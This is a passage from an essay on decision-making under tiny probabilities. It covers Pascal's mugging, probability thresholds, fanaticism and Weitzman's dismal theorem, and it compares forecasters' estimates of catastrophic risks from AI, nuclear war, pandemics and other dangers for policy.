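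Pascal may have erred by assigning the same probability to every promise, although he had earlier doubted the promise of 20,000 livres more than the promise of 100. If he had halved his probability each time the promise doubled, a larger promise would not have raised the expected payoff. A swindler can promise a thousand quadrillion days as easily as ten, so a huge promise is some evidence of a swindle. But nothing guarantees that the probability falls as fast as the promise grows. The mugger can make his offer a million times larger by adding one word, and it is hard to see why that should make him a million times less believable.

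In Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that neither version involves infinite rewards, unlike Pascal's wager about God, so the problem can't be dismissed as a paradox of infinity.

### Thresholds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 quadrillion

The simplest defence against the mugger is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Buffon, an 18th-century French naturalist, set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. That was roughly the chance, according to his mortality tables, that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and he thought such men didn't worry about it. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, gives three other proposals: about 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel, and 1 in 2 quadrillion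 from the philosopher Bradley Monton.

Pascal could refuse the mugger under any of these thresholds, but the choice of threshold affects which real risks can be ignored. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million. That is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, equal to Borel's, and two billion times Monton's.

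In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of something good enough is always better than a modest benefit for certain. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson considers the main arguments against it, including Monton's argument that people only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a very long series of bets because the results average out, but nobody lives long enough for that to happen with bets that win once in a quadrillion tries. Wilkinson grants that this has some force for choices about one's own life, but replies that a great many people make moral choices, so the results can average out across everyone.

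That reply is weaker for preventing extinction than for most charity. A million people who each buy malaria nets have a million separate chances of saving somebody. If they all work to prevent the same catastrophe, their efforts all depend on a single event, so most likely either all of them will make a difference or none will.

Another argument, from the philosopher Nicholas Smith, is that nobody can calculate with perfect precision, so any rule for making decisions has to allow a small margin of error. People may ignore events with zero probability, so with this margin they may also ignore events whose probability is very close to zero. Wilkinson answers that a rule for ignoring small probabilities needs a margin too. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, they may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything.

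Wilkinson also doubts that people's intuitions about tiny probabilities are very reliable. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as willing to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. So a risk that feels too small to matter may be as large as 1%.

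### Dividing a risk and adding risks up

Suppose we ignore any possibility with a probability below 1 in 10,000, and AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction. Someone could divide that 1% into 200 equally likely scenarios, each with its own weapon and date. Each scenario would have a 1 in 20,000 chance, so we would ignore all 200 and therefore the entire 1% risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that anyone who ignores improbable possibilities cannot avoid this problem, because their decisions will depend on how someone describes the world.

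Small risks also add up. Buffon's man of 56 may ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying today. If he does the same every day for a year, he has ignored a 3.6% chance of dying, which is large enough to justify writing a will. Similarly, if a thousand independent dangers each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying humanity, the chance that at least one does so is about 1%.

Barrington also objects that a threshold treats all risks below it alike. Someone using Buffon's threshold would not care whether a risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 20 billion, or whether a 1 in 20,000 chance was of a broken leg or of human extinction.

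Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, suggest a better version of the rule, which sets an outcome aside only if the total probability of all outcomes at least as bad is below the threshold. Outcomes that are set aside can still break ties. The 200 AI scenarios would count together as a 1% risk, so nobody could justify ignoring that risk by dividing it up. But the man of 56 could still ignore his risk every morning, because he makes a new decision each day.

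The improved rule also gives strange results near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and a government must choose between two policies. One policy has a 0.9 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth, and the other has a 1.1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person. The rule favours the first policy, although its expected death toll is 720,000 and the other's is about 0.0001.

### The cost of ignoring tiny probabilities, and of not ignoring them

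Beckstead and Thomas show that every alternative has unwelcome consequences. They imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of about 99.8%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, she has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of living for 10^50,000 years, and she dies that night.

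Each trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. She could refuse one of the trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid, or accept them all, which they call reckless. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A timid person has to say that, at some point, no increase in the reward, however large, could justify a minute extra risk. The most natural reason would be that there is a limit to how good things can get. But if the value of the whole world is limited, the good a person can do depends on how close the world already is to that limit. Helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could then be almost worthless because life had gone wonderfully in distant galaxies. In Wilkinson's version of this objection, a donor choosing between two charities might have to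 find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

Wilkinson adds a dilemma for anyone who would not give up saving one life for certain in exchange for a 1 in a billion chance of saving any number of lives. If they would give up something smaller, such as curing one headache, then multiplying the benefits on both sides by the same amount can reverse their preference. If they would not give up any benefit, however trivial, there must be two almost identical probabilities where they would never prefer an astronomical benefit at the lower probability to a trivial benefit at the higher one.

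Recklessness has its own problems. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes flipping a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip creates 2 happy lives, heads on the second creates 4, heads on the third creates 8, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected total, because it creates twice as many lives as the one before but is half as likely. The number of possible results is unlimited, so the expected total is infinite, although the actual number of lives is always finite. A reckless person would therefore be disappointed by any result and want to exchange it for another go.

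Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows how this could cost them money. Suppose they own a slightly better coin, which always creates one extra life. They know that once they see its result, they will pay $100 to exchange that result for a toss of the ordinary coin. To prevent this, they pay $50 in advance not to be offered the exchange, even though they could decline it for free.

Reckless people also have to prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas note that infinite harms cause similar problems. Someone who reasons this way can't use expected value to rank AI above nuclear war, because both would rank below anything with the slightest chance of affecting an infinite number of lives.

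Kosonen concludes that the debate is unresolved. Much of it doesn't matter for decisions about catastrophes on Earth, provided one counts only people alive today. The loss then can't exceed eight billion deaths, so Pascal's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion would mean less than a millionth of an expected death. A probability of 1 in a million would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which could justify a fairly expensive precaution. Decision-makers therefore don't need a fixed threshold. They can ignore a risk if its expected loss, from all causes together, is too small to justify the cheapest precaution that would help.

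### What regulators mean by one in a million

Regulators use thresholds, and the best known is 1 in a million. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration adopted it for residues of cancer-causing animal drugs in food, treating a residue as safe if it gave a person no more than a 1 in a million chance of cancer over a lifetime. The agency had earlier proposed 1 in 100 million. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cleans up polluted sites, it generally aims for a lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

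Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers a 1 in a million chance of death *per year* broadly acceptable. Over 80 years, that adds up to about 1 in 12,500, which is about 80 times the American threshold of a 1 in a million lifetime risk of cancer. The difference in the risk of death is even larger, because many people survive cancer.

These thresholds apply to the extra risk that one source imposes on one person. If a drug residue gave each of 340 million Americans a 1 in a million lifetime risk of cancer, about 340 of them would get cancer from it over several decades. A 1 in a million chance of human extinction would also give each American a 1 in a million risk of death, but either everyone would die or no one would. The American agencies also make deliberately cautious assumptions, so the true cancer risk is probably lower than the official figure. A best estimate of the risk of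 extinction has no such safety margin.

Regulators tend to be stricter about accidents that could kill many people at once. The British guidance treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Keeping the expected number of deaths the same for human extinction would give a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year. The rule wasn't designed for extinction, and nobody could show that a real danger was below that limit, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger than the limit itself.

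Even the standards for individuals give little reason to dismiss the risk from AI. The superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 38 times the highest risk in the EPA's usual range.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from some dangers has no limit, even though their worst outcomes are extremely unlikely. He called this a dismal theorem and applied it to climate change, where scientists can't rule out a very high climate sensitivity.

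The argument begins with uncertainty about how much outcomes vary. Let y be how far future consumption falls below its expected level, on a logarithmic scale. If y is 1, consumption is about 37% of what people expected, and if y is 2, about 14%. If y follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation, people can be confident that falls of ten standard deviations almost never happen.

In practice they have to estimate the standard deviation from limited data. The true value could be much larger than the data suggest, so they have to average over many bell curves, some of them very wide. The result is a fat-tailed distribution. This is how much difference it makes with ten observations and a standard neutral prior:

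| Size of the fall | Chance if the standard deviation is known | Chance if it is estimated from ten observations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3,700 |
| 10 standard deviations | 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 1.3 million |

More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite number of observations turns it back into a bell curve.

An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. In terms of y, the value of an extra dollar grows like e^(ηy).

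To work out how much people should pay now for an extra dollar in the future, one multiplies its value in each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. For large y, the terms are roughly proportional to

e^(ηy) / y^(n+1)

where n is the number of observations. The top of this fraction eventually grows much faster than the bottom, so the sum is infinite. With a known standard deviation, the probabilities would fall fast enough to keep it finite. If η is above 1, the expected loss of wellbeing is infinite as well.

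Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. Assuming a minimum level of consumption makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends heavily on the minimum chosen. He thought economists should therefore be much less confident in ordinary cost-benefit analyses of climate change.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where people are strongly averse to risk, the tail is very fat, and society cannot learn about the danger and respond in time.

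He particularly objected to the assumption that life gets worse without limit as consumption approaches zero, because it implies that people would pay almost anything to avoid a minute chance of losing everything. An example with η set at 2 shows how extreme this is. Suppose there is a 1 in a million chance that consumption will fall to a small fraction of its present level. This is how much of their consumption people should be willing to give up to eliminate that chance:

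| Consumption if the disaster happens | Share people should give up |
|---|---|
| 1% of today's | 0.01% |
| A millionth of today's | 50% |
| A billionth of today's | 99.9% |

A person would starve if their consumption fell to a millionth or a billionth of its present level, so it makes little sense to pay twice as much to avoid the larger fall. If death is the worst that can happen and is only finitely bad, the expected loss is finite.

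Nordhaus's other conditions also matter, because a fat tail isn't enough if the damage grows more slowly than the probability falls. Extreme warming would take many decades, so governments would have time to cut emissions further if the climate turned out to be unusually sensitive.

This last reply is less reassuring about AI, because a sudden takeover might leave no time to respond. But Weitzman's theorem doesn't show that the expected loss from AI is infinite, since at most eight billion people now alive can die. The first part of his argument carries over best. Anyone who calls a catastrophe nearly impossible because it lies far outside past experience should check how well they know the range of what can happen.

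### Is concern about AI a Pascal's wager?

People who put the risk of extinction from AI at 1% or 10% may be wrong about the probability, but they are not relying on a tiny one. Critics sometimes say that people who worry about this risk have fallen for Pascal's wager or Pascal's mugging, which is a poor objection to estimates this high. Even the median estimate among the sceptics in the 2023 project on AI disagreements, 0.12%, is twelve times Buffon's threshold, the highest of the four thresholds.

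*Some thoughts on fanaticism* distinguishes fanatical theories from merely demanding ones. A demanding theory may require enormous sacrifices, but only when they are likely or certain to do good. If someone wants to halt AI development because of a 10% risk, a critic can reasonably object that this sacrifices too much, which is different from objecting that the probability is small enough to ignore.

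The objection is stronger against an individual's reasons for working on the problem, because one person's effect on the risk may be tiny even if the risk is not. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggest at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. If smaller amounts help in proportion, a $1,000 donation has a 1 in 100 billion chance of preventing one, which is far below every threshold except Monton's.

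Whether a probability seems small enough to ignore depends on whether one considers each donor separately or all donors together, as it did when AI catastrophe was divided into 200 scenarios. A million donors giving $1,000 each have a 1 in 100,000 chance between them. The EA Forum article compares working on such causes to voting, which many people consider worthwhile even though a single vote hardly ever decides an election. Greaves and MacAskill point out that wearing a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride does not seem fanatical, although the ride carries only about a 1 in a million risk of death.

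Their estimate also allows a comparison that ignores future generations and involves no wager. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, $1 billion saves 80,000 lives in expectation, or one life per $12,500. The malaria charity in Wilkinson's example saves one for $2,000. On these figures, someone who cares only about people alive today should give to the malaria charity, but a government that routinely spends millions of dollars to save a life should find the AI spending cheap.

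Some arguments about extinction do resemble the mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint by appealing to the enormous number of people who might live in the future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action affects whether they do. But buying him a pint could just as easily make extinction more likely. A donor to AI safety needs a reason to expect the money to lower the risk, because some projects could raise it, for instance by speeding up the development of dangerous systems.

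### Thorstad and Chappell on 1% credence

A 1% chance that everyone dies means 80 million expected deaths, which is reason to take it seriously even without considering future generations. Some people make a much stronger claim, that reducing the risk of extinction is more valuable than almost anything else because of how many people could live in the future. That claim usually depends on what David Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the risk of existential catastrophe is high now, perhaps 10% to 20% this century, but will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 or more and stay low for a million years or longer.

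Suppose, for example, that the risk this century is 20%, and someone can lower it to 19%. If the risk stays at 20% in every later century, survivors of this one can expect only about four more, so the reduction adds an expected 0.04 centuries, or four years. If the risk instead falls to 1 in 100,000 from the next century onwards, survivors can expect about 100,000 more centuries, and the same reduction adds about 1,000 centuries.

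Suppose someone gives the time of perils only a 1% chance. The reduction is still worth about ten centuries, roughly 250 times as much as it would be if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Chappell (2025) argues more generally, in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, that a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, even if a model that deserves 99% credence implies that little is at stake. Chappell criticises an earlier paper by Thorstad for treating the conclusion that the time of perils is "probably false" as enough to undermine the case for reducing existential risk.

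Thorstad replies that supporters of the hypothesis can't assume the 1% without argument. There are countless detailed claims about the distant future, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they contradict one another. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he says he would happily give it a probability below 10^−100. In his view, a strong claim about the future starts with a negligible probability, and people have to argue for anything higher.

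Their disagreement is easier to see if the argument is written out:

1. If a model with enormous stakes has at least a 1% chance of being right, and no opposite possibility cancels it out, then the expected stakes are enormous.
2. The time of perils hypothesis has at least a 1% chance of being right.
3. No opposite possibility cancels it out.

Chappell's post defends the first premise, which follows from how expected value works. Thorstad would need much more evidence to accept the second. He also challenges the third by imagining a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures every living being for a very long time. He asks why people may give good futures a 1% chance without arguing for it, but not this one.

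In the comments on Thorstad's post, Chappell answered that the 1% was only an illustration for readers who already had similar priors, and that the dystopian futures were not remotely as credible as the time of perils. A comment on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* also accepts that other high stakes within the remaining 99% could outweigh or cancel the 1%. So neither side denies the arithmetic, and the remaining dispute is mostly about a prior.

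In the example above, the 1% could be much lower without changing the conclusion. The time of perils hypothesis would contribute as much as the constant-risk model at a probability of about 1 in 25,000. Thorstad says it isn't obvious that the hypothesis has a probability anywhere near 1%, or even 10^−5 or 10^−15. He divides it into four claims, the first of which is that risk is high now. For all four to be true together with a probability of 10^−15, their probabilities would have to average about 1 in 5,600, with each claim's probability assuming the ones before it. That seems far too low for at least the first claim. To reach 1%, the average would have to be about 32%, which also needs some defense, especially for the claim that there will be no exceptions for a million years.

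Thorstad's strongest point is that repeatedly accepting small probabilities makes the combined probability far smaller. Someone might give a 1% chance each to the time of perils, an enormous future population, and the ethical theory that makes such a population so important. If these are independent, the chance that all three are right is one in a million. With a dozen such assumptions, it is 10^−24, which is below even Monton's threshold. Anyone who still wants to act on a probability that small has to accept the consequences of recklessness that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

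## Ranking risks when the estimates are unreliable

Governments must divide limited money and attention among the dangers that are too probable to ignore. They could rank these dangers by probability if the estimates were reliable, but some published estimates for the same danger differ by a factor of several hundred, and many that look alike are for different outcomes.

### Estimates for nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, natural hazards and AI

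The best-known list comes from *The Precipice*, which Toby Ord published in 2020. For each danger he gave his probability that it would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. In the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters estimated two narrower outcomes by 2100: extinction (a population below 5,000) and a global catastrophe. Hadshar sets their median answers beside Ord's figures:

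| Danger | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe by 2120 | XPT, 2022: extinction by 2100 | XPT, 2022: global catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | No estimate | No estimate |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
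| All causes | 17% | 1% | 9.05% |

Ord's column is not directly comparable with the other two because it covers twenty more years and includes permanent collapse or loss of control as well as extinction. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), Ord said he dates a catastrophe from the point of no return, which for climate change could come centuries before the worst effects. He also said the figures were his own subjective estimates and that the evidence in the book would not force a reader to accept them.

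His wider definition could explain much of the gap on AI, but it is less likely to explain a 330-fold gap on engineered pandemics.

The XPT figures in the two pandemic rows also differ from the rest because they come from a single survey held after the main tournament. The organisers had kept engineered pandemics out of the tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The climate change entries are blank because the organisers did not ask about that risk, so the blanks don't show that it is low. Even if they had asked, the XPT's definition of a global catastrophe would have excluded a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity over fifty years instead of five.

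The bottom row isn't a sum either, because participants estimated the total separately. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from the listed dangers add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for all causes. Medians don't have to add up, but anyone who agrees with all of these estimates thinks unlisted causes are more likely to cause extinction than AI is.

Ord ranks engineered pandemics well above nuclear war, while the superforecasters reverse that order for extinction. Hadshar writes that the superforecasters agree with Ord about the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, but their ratios for AI and nuclear war differ. Ord considers AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters' figures imply that it is five times as likely to cause extinction.

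The superforecasters' own ranking of these two dangers changes with the severity of the outcome and the deadline:

| Outcome | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Global catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% |

Whether AI or nuclear war ranks higher by expected deaths depends on how many people die in catastrophes that leave survivors. By 2100, extinction accounts for about 30 million expected deaths from AI and 6 million from nuclear war. Catastrophes with survivors add to both totals, especially for nuclear war. If they kill 800 million people on average, the totals are about 44 million for AI and 37 million for nuclear war. If they kill two billion, the totals are about 65 million for AI and 84 million for nuclear war.

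One can sometimes update a ranking without new numbers. In 2020 Ord put the risks from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions path no longer looked realistic and scientists had narrowed the range of climate sensitivity. He judged that nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk had withdrawn. He gave no new probabilities, but these changes are enough to rank nuclear war above climate change.

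### How AI's rank depends on the pace of progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, also surveys a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. Panellists estimated the risk of a global catastrophe under different assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

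| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | About 30% | 67% |

With rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5% for everything except AI. With slow progress, the 2% risk from AI is about 30% of the total, so the total is just under 7%, which again leaves about 5% for everything else. These medians fit together only roughly, but they suggest that the speed of progress hardly affects the other risks. The risk from AI rises from less than half of the other risks combined under slow progress to about twice their combined risk under rapid progress.

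The panel also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Those who attributed a large share to it argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main dangers other than AI were substantial on their own. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under pandemics, and their rankings would differ even if they expected the same events.

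Ranking AI without assuming a scenario requires a probability for each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* has only a rough substitute. On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would pick the rapid scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030, and 28% would pick the slow one. These are forecasts of how panellists will vote, not probabilities of the scenarios, and the institute revised its wording after critics pointed out the difference.

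If we use them as weights anyway, and assume that the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is between 3.8% and 7.8%. The other dangers together come to about 5%, so even the average doesn't show whether they are larger or smaller than the AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI with human-level general abilities by 2050. That is some reason to give the rapid scenario, which requires it by 2030, less than half the weight.

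LEAP also asked about a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035. For the experts, this implies about a 31% chance of such an event by then. Both groups most often expected it to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure.

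In 2022 the superforecasters were much less worried than the AI experts about extinction, but the LEAP superforecasters are slightly more worried than the LEAP experts about these smaller harms. Whether superforecasters think AI is less dangerous than experts do therefore depends on the size of the disaster.

### Two ranges that produce two rankings

People can agree about how uncertain two risks are and still rank them differently. Suppose researchers agree that a new technology has between a 0.01% and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a volcano has between a 0.1% and a 0.3% chance. To say which is the greater risk, they have to reduce each range to a single figure:

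| Summary figure | New technology | Volcano | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | 0.01% | 0.1% | Volcano |
| Median, with belief spread evenly over orders of magnitude | 0.1% | 0.17% | Volcano |
| Mean, with belief spread in the same way | 0.21% | 0.18% | New technology |
| Halfway between the two ends | 0.505% | 0.2% | New technology |
| Highest value | 1% | 0.3% | New technology |

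If belief is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, there is a 62% chance that the volcano is the more dangerous of the two. The technology still has the higher mean probability, 0.21%, and the mean is what matters if both would kill the same number of people and the same money would remove the same share of either risk. But spreading belief evenly over the probabilities themselves raises the technology's mean to 0.505%, and the agreed range doesn't determine which spread is right.

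A wide range is also a reason to do more research before choosing. Suppose there is only enough money to eliminate one of the two risks. Choosing the technology removes 0.21 percentage points of risk on average. If the researchers could first learn the technology's true risk from a study, they could choose the volcano whenever the technology turned out to be the smaller risk, and they would remove 0.29 points on average. A similar study of the volcano would be less useful because its range is so narrow.

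### The case against using these probabilities in policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI at all (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024). In their view, to be legitimate, a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, must give them reasons. They think a probability counts as a reason only if whoever produced it can explain it to a sceptic.

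One way to justify a probability is to point to past cases. Car insurers' estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they use for comparison, but that is accurate enough for selling insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it from any of the sets of past cases proposed for comparison, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution.

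A forecaster could rely on a theory instead. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate, based on guesses about the brain, of how much computing power human-level AI would need. Even if that estimate were correct, we still wouldn't know whether anyone could control such an AI.

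Without past cases or a theory, the forecaster has to rely on judgment, and the XPT shows how much judgments differ. A quarter of its AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found ordinary speculation, including the idea that AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold.

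A good track record could justify trusting a forecaster who can't give good reasons for an estimate, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can demonstrate skill at estimating the probability of rare catastrophes. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it exactly and one who never reports less than 1%. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet by their calculation, the first would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and a trillion to have the same chance of getting the better Brier score.

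These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, about events with every probability from 0 to 1. Luck therefore affects their scores much more than their forecasts of the rare events that matter. A better test would give both forecasters the same thousand questions about events whose true chances range from 0 to 1%. The second forecaster would expect ten of the events to happen, but only about five would, which would usually give the first forecaster the better score. The test could identify people who never go below 1%, but it couldn't distinguish a chance of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million.

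Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of estimates of extinction risk from AI and help even if that risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they consider such restrictions unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

A forecaster who had worked at the institute behind the XPT replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make predictions, only in vaguer words. "Negligible" might mean one in a million to one reader and 1% to another. "Optimistic" is similarly vague, and Narayanan and Kapoor needed a number to explain what they meant by it in their essay. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic,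 which puts their own limit near 0.015%.

The reply also defends forecasts as a way to track a changing risk. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine by the end of 2022. Their forecast had reached 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts on questions like this one, which had many rough precedents and an answer within weeks.

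Stating probabilities as numbers lets readers find mistakes that they could not find in words such as "very unlikely". Another example in the reply shows this unintentionally. A sceptic estimates a one in a million chance of extinction from AI and a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day. The attack happens, and the sceptic raises the extinction estimate to 1 in 1,000. Under Bayes' rule, however, observing an event with a 1% chance can multiply the probability of another claim by at most 100, so the estimate could rise only to 1 in 10,000.

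Scott Alexander has made the more general point that being unable to predict how something will turn out is no reason to expect it to turn out well. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay applied the same idea to their advice, asking how they can be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader also asked why policies that should help even when the risk is negligible wouldn't also help when it is high.

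One possible answer to the first question is that someone can know a measure would increase a risk without knowing how large the risk is, just as a doctor can know that smoking is bad for a patient without knowing the patient's chance of cancer. But Narayanan and Kapoor would then need evidence about the effects of restrictions, and the lack of a reference class makes that evidence hard to find too. The second question exposes a gap in their argument. They argue that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable rule for governments, but deciding who has to justify a policy doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely.

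### Decisions that don't need an agreed probability

People who can't agree on a probability can often agree on what to do, because a decision changes only at a particular threshold. If a precaution removes some share of a risk, it is worth its cost when the probability is above

p* = cost / (loss × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a government values each life at $1 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. A $10 billion programme that removed a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 would be worthwhile if that risk was above 1 in 80,000. The XPT's AI experts put the risk at 3%, its superforecasters at 0.38%, and the superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts at 0.088%. All three groups should support the programme, and they don't need to settle whose estimate is right first.

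A drastic measure that cost $10 trillion and removed half of the risk would have a threshold of 0.25%. The first two groups should support it and the third should oppose it, so their disagreement affects the decision. The decision also depends on how much of the risk a measure removes. If restrictions on AI would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, no probability is high enough to justify them on these grounds, and people who argue only about p(doom) overlook whether the restrictions would reduce it.

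Fixed probability thresholds don't account for the cost of reducing a risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would normally require action. A government that acted only above 10% would ignore the 1% risk by 2030 that LEAP's experts estimated under rapid progress, even if halving it would cost almost nothing.

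Some measures are worth their cost at any plausible probability. Ord recommends cleaning the air in offices and schools with better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. This would protect people from an engineered virus, even one that nobody had detected yet, and reduce colds and flu every winter. If the winter benefits alone covered the cost, the measure would be worth taking whether the chance of catastrophe from an engineered pandemic was 3.3% or 0.01%. Such measures are a good place to start, but a government that did only what everyone could agree on would in effect be acting on the lowest estimate, and its response may be far too small if the higher figure is right.

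Risks can also usefully be ranked by how much risk the same effort would remove, instead of by their size. Suppose $1 billion would remove either a thousandth of a 1% risk or a twentieth of a 0.1% risk. Spending it on the smaller risk would remove five times as much risk. According to Ord, none of the proposed methods for deflecting asteroids would work on one big enough to threaten extinction, so money for deflection might do little to reduce that danger, even if the danger were much larger.

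XPT participants seem to have made this distinction. When they divided an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the dangers, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. But when they divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nothing was spent on any of the dangers, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought AI deserved less money overall but was underfunded at the time.

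All of these comparisons require a forecast of what happens without the extra effort, and published estimates seldom include one. Ord's total risk estimate of one in six assumes that humanity will recognize the dangers and respond. If people mostly ignored them, he would put the risk at one in three, and he thinks a determined effort could eliminate most of that. Someone who used the one in six to measure what action could achieve would understate it by about half.

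### Why averting one catastrophe changes the case for averting another

Even with perfect estimates of every probability, loss and cost, a government could not simply rank the dangers and work down the list. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that large precautions affect one another's value.

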